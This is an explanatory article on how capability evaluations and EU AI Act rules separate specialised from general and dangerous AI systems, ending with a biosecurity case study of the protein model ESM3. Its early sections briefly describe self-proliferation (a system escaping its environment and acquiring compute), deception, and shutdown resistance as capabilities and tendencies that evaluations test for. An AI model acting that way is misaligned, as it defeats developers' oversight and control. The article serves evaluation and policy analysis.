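# How capability evaluations distinguish specialised from dangerous AI abilities

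## What do evaluators mean by a specialised system and by a dangerous one?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do when testers try to get its best performance. Developers and regulators use these tests to judge how much care a new system needs. For example, a developer may be choosing between a public release and access for a few vetted customers, or a regulator may be considering stricter controls on who can use the system.

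People often confuse two properties of an AI system, its breadth and its danger. A specialised system performs competently only in a single domain or a narrow set of tasks, while a general-purpose model performs competently across a wide range of distinct tasks. A dangerous capability is one that could materially contribute to severe harm, whether through a person's misuse or the system's own actions. Both specialised and general-purpose systems can have dangerous capabilities or lack them.

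*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that a test that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a release with serious consequences. But a test that is too strict holds back a useful system, and people may have stopped trusting the test by the time a real danger appears.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers add tests for danger in this sense to their existing tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness. The group came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. They used "extreme" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or political disruption of similar severity. Their list of nine dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation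 (a system's ability to break out of its environment, earn money, buy computing power and use it to run further AI systems). The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had already tested the language models GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release.

The practice has since become routine among the large developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), twelve companies published or updated documents in 2025 that tie safeguards to capability levels, and a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of the practice into law. Governments have also set up institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, that run their own tests.

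### What the tests measure

Evaluators may test a model or a system. A model is the program that turns inputs into outputs, such as GPT-4. A system combines one or more models with other components; ChatGPT, with its chat window, filters and web access, is a system. A scaffold, or harness, is software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a work loop. A very simple scaffold might only give the model a calculator. Because these additions change what the whole can do, Shevlane and colleagues wanted evaluators to study models both with and without them. The claim that "the model cannot do this" therefore doesn't specify what was tested. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what a proper identification includes: the exact version, any fine-tuning (extra training for a particular purpose), the settings, the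 tools, and the number of queries or amount of text allowed.

The most familiar kind of test is a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a standard way of scoring them, such as five hundred algebra problems with an answer key. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and compare, but a score depends on the particular mix of tasks. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) illustrates this with mazes. An agent that solves eight mazes out of ten will solve fewer if the testers swap in harder ones, even though its maze-solving ability hasn't changed.

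Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, has a standard way of separating ability from the difficulty of the test, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set out for AI. Each system has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty b, and the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where the number a sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get harder. With a = 1, a system has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, about an 88% chance on a task two units easier and about 12% on one two units harder. Nobody observes θ directly. Evaluators infer it from the pattern of passes and failures, and the tasks nearly always draw on other skills as well.

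That inference fails if the system did less than it could have. Evaluators try to prevent this through elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget they use to bring an ability out. Shevlane and colleagues recall that, many months after the earlier language model GPT-3 appeared, researchers demonstrated that prompting it to work through intermediate steps could significantly improve its performance. One developer's policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes and grades, calls for fine-tuning and whichever tools help most, with resources in proportion to those the feared attackers could command. Under that policy, evaluators who fear a state laboratory would have to put in much more effort than those who fear a lone amateur.

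### From a feared harm to a test

A threat model is a stated account of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and where AI would help. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, describes threat modelling as iterative work, usually done in consultation with experts in the relevant field. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system, and fears that it could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. Suppose the official is worried about insiders, meaning developers whom the infrastructure operator already employs. Evaluators then don't need to test for general programming skill, which the insiders already have, or for the ability to scout the target from outside, which they don't need. One ability the insiders may well lack is moving from machine to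 machine inside the network while still running malicious code, so evaluators would test the AI system for that.

The official also needs a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. For the insider case, Gekker and colleagues suggest the ability to produce malicious code that can spread from inside the network with a high probability of escaping standard security software. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), the usual purpose of comparing a model with such a threshold is to argue that misuse is implausible because the model lacks the necessary capability, so no safeguards are required. The case for omitting safeguards therefore depends heavily on tests that the model fails.

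Nobody can run the insider scenario on a working power station, so evaluators use a proxy task, a safer or cheaper substitute for the activity of interest. Shevlane and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's game "Make-me-say", a proxy for manipulation in which a language model has to get an unsuspecting conversation partner to say a particular word. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) has developers derive their proxies from risk models and use the results as evidence on whether the risk is acceptable. The weak point is the link between the proxy and the real task. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that failure at a proxy is reassuring only if success at the dangerous task requires success at the proxy. Make-me-say does not obviously meet that standard, because someone can be bad at word games and still be good at talking people out of their savings.

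The threat model may also involve a person using the AI as an assistant. Uplift is how much better a person performs with AI than the same kind of person performs without it. A study might set novices a harmless laboratory-planning task, giving half of them a chatbot and the other half only ordinary web search. The comparison group needs web search because real attackers have it, and without it the study would overstate how much the chatbot helps. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express the result as a ratio, U = HAI / H, the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people alone. They also ask for a run in which the AI does the task by itself, to check whether the person contributed anything.

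A ratio of 1 means that the AI made no difference. If people alone achieve nothing, H is zero and U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a flag for a new capability that deserves the highest level of scrutiny. The ratio is easy to read, but it doesn't show how often people succeed without the AI. An assistant that raises the success rate from 1% to 5% and one that raises it from 15% to 75% both have U = 5, but the jump to 75% matters far more for estimating how many attacks would succeed. When H is zero, a single lucky participant using the AI is enough to make U infinite. Evaluators therefore need to report the raw success rates alongside the ratio.

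### Breadth and danger as separate axes

Four familiar kinds of system fill the four combinations.

| | No known route to severe harm | Could plausibly contribute to severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Specialised** | Chess engine | Protein-design model |
| **General-purpose** | Small chatbot | Frontier model |

A chess engine beats every human player, but owning one doesn't help anyone cause severe harm, so superhuman skill alone is not a sign of danger. A protein-design model cannot write a letter, but it can propose molecules with properties that a biologist wants, and some of its abilities could in principle help someone who wants a toxin. A small chatbot that runs on a phone has broad abilities, such as translating, summarising and writing passable verse, yet it adds little to what a would-be attacker could find with a search engine. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models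 of their time. Their place in the table is provisional because the tests are meant to determine whether a particular model belongs there.

The line between narrow and broad systems is less clear than it looks in the table. Bengio and colleagues define narrow AI as a system for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. Their glossary calls AI tools for biology and chemistry "specialised", yet they list AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2, which model proteins and other biological molecules, among general-purpose systems. They do so because people can adapt such models to a variety of jobs. For example, a model that predicts the structure of proteins also helps to predict how proteins interact and where small molecules bind to them. But those jobs all lie within one domain, so a model that does only them is specialised by the definition given above.

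More general systems tend to be more dangerous. Shevlane and colleagues argue that more capable models do well at a wider range of tasks, which creates more opportunities to cause harm. They also expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several dangerous capabilities, which a general system is more likely to have. But they add that the user, other people or other AI systems can sometimes supply a missing capability. A trained biologist using a protein-design model, for example, does not need the model to plan, persuade or write code.

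### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a system can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. Shevlane and colleagues proposed dangerous-capability evaluations to test for the first and what they called alignment evaluations to test for the second. Alignment evaluations look for tendencies such as resisting shutdown or pursuing long-term goals that neither the developer nor the user supplied.

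A capable system can still do ordinary work badly because of its tendencies. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a system that has the skill to assign staff to tasks but does it badly because of a bias about age or gender. They also argue that capabilities and tendencies need different mathematics, because more capability never hurts on a task, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong. For example, a system might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best on average. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, though both may be able to calculate the averages.

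Their model therefore gives each task a lower and an upper limit on the tendency, and multiplies two curves of the kind shown earlier, one rising at the lower limit and one falling at the upper. After some rescaling, the probability of success is 1 in the middle of the band and roughly one half at either edge. If the upper limit goes to infinity, so that more of the tendency never lowers the probability of success, the formula reduces to the one for capability. They tried the model on four tendencies, including risk aversion and a readiness to talk at length about things one does not know. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) adds more tendencies, and notes that the EU's AI Code of Practice also suggests considering propensities.

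Evaluators judge whether a system is dangerous primarily by its capabilities. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned (disposed to act against its developers' intentions). In cases of misuse, a person supplies the bad intent, so the model's good behaviour is a safeguard only to the extent that it is hard to bypass. If a model refuses to write malicious code, the refusal is evidence about its propensity, but it doesn't show whether the model could write the code once someone had trained the refusals away.

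Many systems that the rule labels dangerous will never hurt anyone, because the label sets a level of care and does not predict harm. Before deployment, a system with this label needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance that it will behave as intended. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, also treats dangerous capability as a potential for harm. Whether harm occurs depends further on who uses the model, where it runs and which filters are applied to its output. However, the definition in *FUSE* covers only help to a human attacker and excludes long-running autonomous behaviour, so a low score gives no information about harm from the system's own actions.

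Good evidence about propensity is also harder to get. An AI agent's statement that it does not object to being shut down is weak evidence of what it would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown. Evaluators would have to check behaviour across a very wide range of settings, some of which nobody has thought of yet.

### Two meanings of search

The word "search" has two largely unrelated senses in this field. In one sense, a system explores candidate solutions. A chess engine works through possible continuations and scores the resulting positions, and a mathematical system may generate a thousand attempts at a proof and keep any that are valid. This kind of search depends on a verifier, meaning a program, proof checker, model or person that judges whether a candidate is correct. In the other sense, a system retrieves documents from the web or a company's files and uses their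 contents in its answer. Engineers call the standard version retrieval-augmented generation.

The phrase "search-augmented reasoning system" covers a language model that retrieves what somebody has already written down, explores candidate solutions, or does both. Exploring candidates can turn up a solution that nobody has written down, provided the verifier can recognise it. Anyone who uses the phrase has to specify which kind of search they mean, because the same test can measure different abilities depending on the kind. Gekker and colleagues observe that if a model has to break into a program through a publicly known flaw, and can look the flaw up online, the test measures how well it exploits known weaknesses but not whether it could find a new one.

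## How do evaluators test whether a system is general or specialised?

In the European Union, a company's legal duties depend partly on whether its AI model is general or specialised. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be built into many products. Anyone who puts one on the EU market must document it, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover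 or €15 million.

### A rule based on training compute

The definition leaves open how many tasks make up a wide range and how well a model has to perform them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore contain an indicative criterion, which a model meets if

- its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication, and
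- it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text.

Language here includes speech and computer code. The Commission argues that a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output gives it such a wide range of abilities.

The 10^23 figure is based on a recital in the Act's preamble, under which models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a large amount of training data should count as general. Training compute reflects both quantities, since it is roughly 6 × N × D operations for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens (words or parts of words). A model with a billion parameters would reach 10^23 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

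Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), comparing the draft and final versions, notes that the Commission first proposed 10^22. It raised the figure because the smaller models among its reference examples were research projects from universities and non-profits, which it did not consider representative of the models the Act should cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that, even at the higher figure, the research group Epoch AI counted at least 201 models that had used enough compute and another 126 that might have.

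A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, while one that misses it can qualify by showing significant generality. Most of the Commission's examples involve specialised models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. A model that only transcribes speech meets the criterion because its output is text, but the Commission excludes it as too narrow. A model that only turns lyrics into songs also meets the criterion and is excluded for the same reason. A model for playing chess or forecasting the weather doesn't meet the criterion, because it generates neither language nor pictures from text. Somewhat inconsistently, the Commission treats a model that sharpens images as meeting the criterion, although such a model starts from a picture and not from text.

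These examples are easy because everyone would agree that a transcription model is specialised. A harder case would be a model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP that writes passable letters, summaries and code. The criterion excludes it from the class, and whether the exception includes it depends on the meaning of "significant generality". Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that this term is still undefined. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and says it may take benchmarks into account in future.

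Fine-tuning a general model into a specialist rarely changes its status. The European Commission regards a model fine-tuned by its original developer as the same model at a later stage of its lifecycle. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, another company that fine-tunes the model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

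Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still listed the threshold as 10^23 on 30 July 2026. It gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines, but the Commission's document is dated 18 July 2025, and it describes no change to the criterion. The guidelines, which set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

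### Testing for breadth directly

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose a way to measure generality itself. They wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, and their proposal is not Commission policy. They treat a model as general if it performs competently across several distinct mental abilities. Their starting point is a list of fourteen abilities that earlier researchers had adapted for AI from a standard theory of human intelligence. They select four:

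- attention and search, which means picking out relevant information and finding items that meet given criteria;
- comprehension and compositional expression, which means understanding and producing meaningful content, usually in language;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which means generalising from examples and learning from instructions;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Burden and colleagues accept that other selections of abilities would be defensible. The ten abilities they leave out include planning and social interaction, so a model could qualify as general with little skill at either. Someone worried about manipulation or self-proliferation would want to know how skilled the model is at both.

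Evaluators first define what they are testing, including the model's types of input and output and any tools it may use. Every model must have the same tools, because web search or a calculator can make a model look more general than it is on its own. Evaluators then exclude models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, such as conventional chess engines, before asking any test questions.

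The remaining models take a test built on Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), a collection of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows written rubrics to rate how much each question demands of each ability, on a scale that starts at 0, and human reviewers have checked the ratings. For example, a question about train times buried in a page of dense legal prose might rate 2 for quantitative reasoning and 5 for comprehension.

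If a model gets the train question wrong, evaluators can't tell whether it failed at the arithmetic or the reading. To reduce this ambiguity, when they measure quantitative reasoning at level 2, they leave out every question that demands more than level 2 of any other ability. This rule excludes the train question but keeps one that rates 2 for quantitative reasoning and 1 for comprehension. Some ambiguity remains, because evaluators keep a question that rates 4 for both abilities when they measure either ability at level 4, and a model could fail it for either reason.

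Evaluators then work out how often the model succeeds at each level, and define its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly at level 2, 70% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5 has an ability of 4. The labels also help predict results on new questions. Given one question that a model will get right and one that it will get wrong, a predictor trained on the ADeLe data typically rates the first as more likely to be answered correctly at least 85% of the time.

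Burden and colleagues propose tying ability levels to human performance, so that a regulator can tell what an ability of 4 means. One person in 10^l would be able to answer a question at level l, which is one in ten at level 1 and one in a thousand at level 3. A few dozen paid volunteers per question would be enough to check the lower levels. At level 5, evaluators would need about 100,000 people to expect a single correct answer, so the proposal is to extrapolate from easier questions or recruit experts. The scale would therefore be least certain at the levels used to score the strongest models.

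A question's level also depends on which group of people sets the norm. A physics question that one adult in a thousand can answer may be routine for physicists. Burden and colleagues did not do this norming, so their published results use ADeLe's own scale.

### From four scores to one verdict

The last step is to combine the four abilities. Two hypothetical models show how much the method can matter. One has an ability of 3 in every domain, and the other has 1 in two domains and 5 in the other two.

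| | Even profile (3, 3, 3, 3) | Uneven profile (1, 1, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3 | 3 |
| Geometric mean | 3 | 2.24 |
| Harmonic mean | 3 | 1.67 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, which is 3 for the uneven model. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, here the fourth root of 25, or about 2.2. The harmonic mean is 4 divided by the sum of the reciprocals, here 4 / (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2), or about 1.7. If a regulator sets the cutoff at 2.5, both models count as general under the arithmetic mean, but only the even one does under the other two. A regulator could also count passes, for example by requiring at least 3 in three of the four domains, and the uneven model would fail that rule too. The arithmetic mean is hard to reconcile with the legal definition in a case like this, because two strong domains make up for two where the model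 can do very little.

With real models, the choice of mean made little difference. Burden and colleagues applied the method to fifteen language models, and for twelve the three means were within 0.06 of one another. OpenAI's o1, the highest scorer, had an arithmetic mean of 5.33 and a harmonic mean of 5.19, a gap of 0.14. The researchers conclude that the arithmetic mean may be a reasonable choice because it is the simplest.

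The cutoff mattered far more. By the published arithmetic means, eight of the fifteen models pass at a cutoff of 3 or 3.5, four at 4, and only o1 at 4.5. Results were also sensitive under rules that count how many domains a model passes. If a model has to reach the cutoff in every domain, the class shrinks quickly as the cutoff rises, and a small change in the number of domains required moves several models in or out. Burden and colleagues suggest three domains out of four as one option but leave the final numbers to the authorities.

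They also describe a cutoff of 4 as matching people's intuitions about which models are truly general, and they give GPT-4o as an example. But their table puts GPT-4o at 3.90, just below the cutoff. The four models that pass are o1, the smaller o1-mini, and two fairly small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. A regulator who used this cutoff would have to classify a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model as general, but could not classify GPT-4o that way.

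A bigger problem is that all fifteen are language models, and none is a specialised system, the kind the method is supposed to detect. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, has means of 2.30, 2.28 and 2.26. Its abilities are almost perfectly even, so it fails because it is weak at everything, not because it is narrow. The three means agree closely for the same reason, since they differ only when a system's abilities are uneven. So far the method has separated stronger chatbots from weaker ones. Testing whether it also separates general systems from specialised ones would require running it on a specialised system, such as a model trained only for mathematics.

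### Finding the most advanced models

The AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale effects on areas such as public health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers of these models also have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

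The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the indicative figure for generality. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that the model is well behind the leading models. It cannot rely on safeguards to do so, because the Commission considers that a model with mitigations still poses the risk. The Commission can also place a model below the compute threshold in the class if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

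This presumption is quickly becoming outdated. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission had made reviewing the compute threshold one of its priorities for 2026 but had lowered the priority of work on other criteria for systemic risk.

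*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), another study for the JRC, starts from the observation that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical method that takes a table of models and their scores and finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret that combination, the first principal component, as general capability.

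They ran 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). For each benchmark i they subtracted the average m from a model's score x, divided by the spread s, and multiplied by the weight c from the analysis:

Score = Σ cᵢ (xᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

With their data, and benchmark results written as fractions between 0 and 1, this becomes

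Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

GPT-4o scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 on the four tests, for a combined score of 0.98 (0.99 without rounding). A regulator would pick a model on the borderline of the high-impact class and use its score as the cutoff. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o as an arbitrary illustration, and that cutoff put nine of the 33 models in the class, including GPT-4o. By July 2025 they thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the cutoff every six months, partly because models were close to saturating some of the tests.

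To save money, evaluators would stop testing weak models early. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is ruled out, and so is one that fails to reach about 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH. These minimum scores also exclude models with very uneven results, which the formula alone could let through because it is a weighted sum. A model with perfect marks on the other three tests would score 1.63, well above the cutoff of 0.99, even if it answered no GPQA-diamond question correctly.

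The first component accounts for 69% of the variation between the models, and the standardised benchmarks carry almost equal weight in it. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect a plain average to give much the same ranking, and they offer a simplified version based on one. They also tested how much the ranking changes when benchmarks are removed, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for two identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Removing any one benchmark gave a tau between 0.91 and 0.93, and removing two gave a tau between 0.80 and 0.88. The order is therefore fairly stable, but a very small shift can change the class of a model near the cutoff. Mistral Large, for example, scored 0.94, just under GPT-4o.

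The largest error in the study came from how the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1, which finished 31st out of 33 with a score of −2.66 because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. It scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro, so the early-stopping rule would have cleared it at the first step. Yet in the study by Burden and colleagues, much smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs were among the four best. Hobbhahn and colleagues report the fault and call their table a proof of concept. The table probably contains other errors, since it lists the old and small Llama 2 7B at 73% on the hardest MATH problems and the far stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 57%.

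Their procedure is also designed to compare models fairly, not to get the best performance from each one. Every model gets the same settings on the question-and-answer tests, with no worked examples or special prompting. That is reasonable for ranking models, but it means a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. None of the four benchmarks is a proxy for a harmful activity, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method is suitable for classifying systemic risk. A model is "high-impact" if it is near the front of the field, so it can lose that label when its competitors improve, even if it is still just as able to cause harm.

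### Is generality the right thing to regulate?

Generality seems a poor target for regulation meant to prevent severe harm. Under the AI Act, only general-purpose models can be classed as posing systemic risk. A specialised model is excluded no matter how much compute was used to train it or how dangerous its one ability may be. This is harmless for chess and weather models, but the same reasoning would exclude a protein-design model such as ESM3, because it outputs proteins rather than language or pictures.

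The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses do cover specialised systems, for example in recruitment or critical infrastructure. However, they depend on the provider's intended purpose, as Mayer Brown explains, and the maker of a protein-design tool doesn't intend anyone to produce a toxin with it.

A legal category based on breadth is also open to evasion. Burden and colleagues warn that small changes in performance near a cutoff are hard to handle and that companies could exploit them. For instance, if the rule required competence in all four domains, a developer could avoid it by leaving the model slightly worse at one.

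The case for regulating generality is stronger when the duty is documentation. The Commission points out that other companies build general-purpose models into many products and need to understand a model's abilities before they can meet their own obligations. A provider cannot foresee all those products, so it makes sense to require the information from the provider once. The duty exists because of the model's breadth, whether or not the model is dangerous. Compute also has a practical advantage, because a small company can estimate it before training begins and without running a large set of tests.

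Evaluators also have some reason to treat generality as a sign of danger, since broader models tend to have more of the abilities that an attacker could combine. This is a reason to examine general models first, but not to exclude specialised ones.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2026), a study for the World Internet Conference, defines "frontier AI" as models at the frontier of capability in either general-purpose or specialised domains, along with agents and robots built on them. The definition has no fixed threshold for parameters or training compute. A leading protein-design model would therefore count as frontier AI even if it could do nothing else.

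The wording is not entirely settled, because Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh add that the core of such systems is typically a large model with high-level abilities across a broad range of tasks. Their definition can be loose because it sets the scope of a study and creates no legal duties. It would need more work as a legal rule, because it literally includes the world's best chess engine and gives developers no number to check before training.

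## Can a specialised system be dangerous, and a general one harmless?

ESM3, the protein model that the EU's rules seem to leave out, is specialised, but some researchers argue that it could contribute to severe harm. That makes it a useful test of whether a model must be general to be dangerous.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) trained the largest version of ESM3, a protein language model, on data about the sequence, structure and function of 2.78 billion natural proteins. They hid random parts of each protein and trained the model to fill them in. A user can then design a protein by specifying some parts and having ESM3 fill in the rest. For example, someone who wants a smaller version of a digestive enzyme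 can fix the few amino acids that do the chemical work, add keywords for the enzyme's function and ask for a chain two-thirds as long. The keywords come from a fixed vocabulary, so the user can't describe the function in a sentence.

Hayes and colleagues used ESM3 to design a new fluorescent protein, the kind that makes some jellyfish glow. They specified six amino acids and the shape of a short stretch of the chain, generated tens of thousands of candidates, ranked them by computer and made 88 in the laboratory. One of these was very different from known proteins and about 50 times dimmer than natural fluorescent ones. A second round, starting from that design, produced a protein about as bright as natural ones that shared only 58% of its sequence with its nearest known relative. ESM3 can therefore find working proteins that nobody has seen before, but the researchers needed two rounds of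 laboratory work to learn which designs worked.

### The argument that ESM3 is dangerous

In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier, namely designing an agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. They based these judgements on the model's documentation and acknowledge that they measured nothing. They also acknowledge that they combine obstacles such as getting materials, finding a laboratory and avoiding detection into a single step.

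Their assessment concerns ESM3-open, the smallest and least capable version, which is also the easiest to misuse because anyone can download it and run it privately. The larger versions are available only through the developer's online service, which filters requests. Qureshi and colleagues say that the core functionality is the same in every size, but the sizes differ a lot in skill. In one of the developers' tests, the model had to build a plausible protein around a set of atoms in fixed positions, with 128 attempts at each of 46 tasks. The smallest version solved 9.5% of the tasks and the largest 26.8%. After extra training on examples of good and bad answers, those figures rose to 18.8% and 65.5%. The developers had also removed virus data from ESM3-open's training set, which made it worse at some of the tasks that matter most for this argument.

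### Why the EU's rules seem to miss it

Qureshi and colleagues argue that only the language condition in the Commission's criterion keeps ESM3 out of the general-purpose class, and so out of the rules on systemic risk. They say that even the smallest version used 1.07 × 10^24 operations, above the compute threshold of 10^23, but the developers' paper attributes that figure to the largest model.

| Parameters | Tokens processed in training | Operations | Compared with 10^23 |
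|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion (short run) | 80 billion | 6.72 × 10^20 | 149 times lower |
| 1.4 billion (long run) | 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 37 times lower |
| 7.7 billion | 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | 4 times lower |
| 98.5 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 11 times higher |

The usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens agrees with the table, giving about 1.06 × 10^24 operations for the largest model and 2.7 × 10^21 for the long run of the smallest. Even one full pass through all 771 billion unique tokens in the full dataset would have taken the smallest model only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. EvolutionaryScale, the company behind ESM3, also lists 10^24 operations alongside the 98-billion-parameter model.

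The correction strengthens the claim that the rules miss ESM3, but it weakens one of the proposed remedies. Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission could drop the language condition from its guidelines. This would cover the 98-billion-parameter model, which is already behind a filtered service, but the model that anyone can download would still be far below the compute threshold. The Commission would also need to lower that threshold or replace it with a test they suggest, of whether a model performs many distinct tasks within one domain.

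Their other remedies don't depend on the mistaken figure. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could decide that ESM3's tasks are varied enough for "significant generality" and then use its power to designate a model as posing systemic risk despite low training compute. Qureshi and colleagues note that the Act's annex for such decisions mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which suggests that lawmakers had biology in mind. The decision would still be hard to justify, because the Commission would have to find both that protein tasks are diverse enough and that the model has high-impact capabilities. The EU could also amend the Act so that systemic risk no longer depends on generality, which would address the problem directly but take years. The researchers prefer a designation now, together with revised guidelines.

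### How much risk do biological tools add?

RAND, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to assess biological tools as a group. According to *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025) rates tools on their capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and technological maturity.

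*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) summarises the index's results. The index found 1,107 tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of these 57, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. In a sample of 57, the 61.5% figure is possible only if the dangerous group had 13, 26, 39 or 52 members. If it had 13, a single tool would shift the figure by about eight percentage points. The index also found no correlation between how useful a tool would be for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, which means that developers of the riskier tools were not noticeably more careful about releasing them.

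A tool can rate highly in such an index without making an attack more likely. Peppin and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Qureshi and colleagues, accept that today's biological tools are highly capable but think they are unlikely to add much to real-world risk. In their view, a tool would have to change an attacker's prospects on its own to make a meaningful difference. They add that there are few robust models of biological risk to check anyone's claims against.

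In reply, *The Case for ESM3* draws on earlier work by Sandberg and Nelson, which models an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed. On this view, a tool can matter even if it doesn't help with every step, because making several steps easier effectively shortens the series. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance at each of seven independent steps, and so about a 0.8% chance of completing all seven. If a tool raises the chance to 75% at four of the steps, the overall chance rises about fivefold, to 4%. If one of the other three steps, such as the laboratory work, instead has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the tool still multiplies the overall chance by about five, but only from about 1 in 64,000 to about 1 in 13,000.

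How worrying that increase is depends on how many people try and how hard the hardest step is. Chan and colleagues report that hands-on skill and physical execution remain substantial barriers, and that no published study has taken a new human pathogen from AI design to experimental validation. These findings support Peppin and colleagues for now. The design barrier is lower, though. Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2, two models trained on DNA, to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked in the laboratory. Another group used a drug-discovery model to list tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. Most of those molecules have not been made, but producing the list did not require a general-purpose model.

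### When a language model operates the tool

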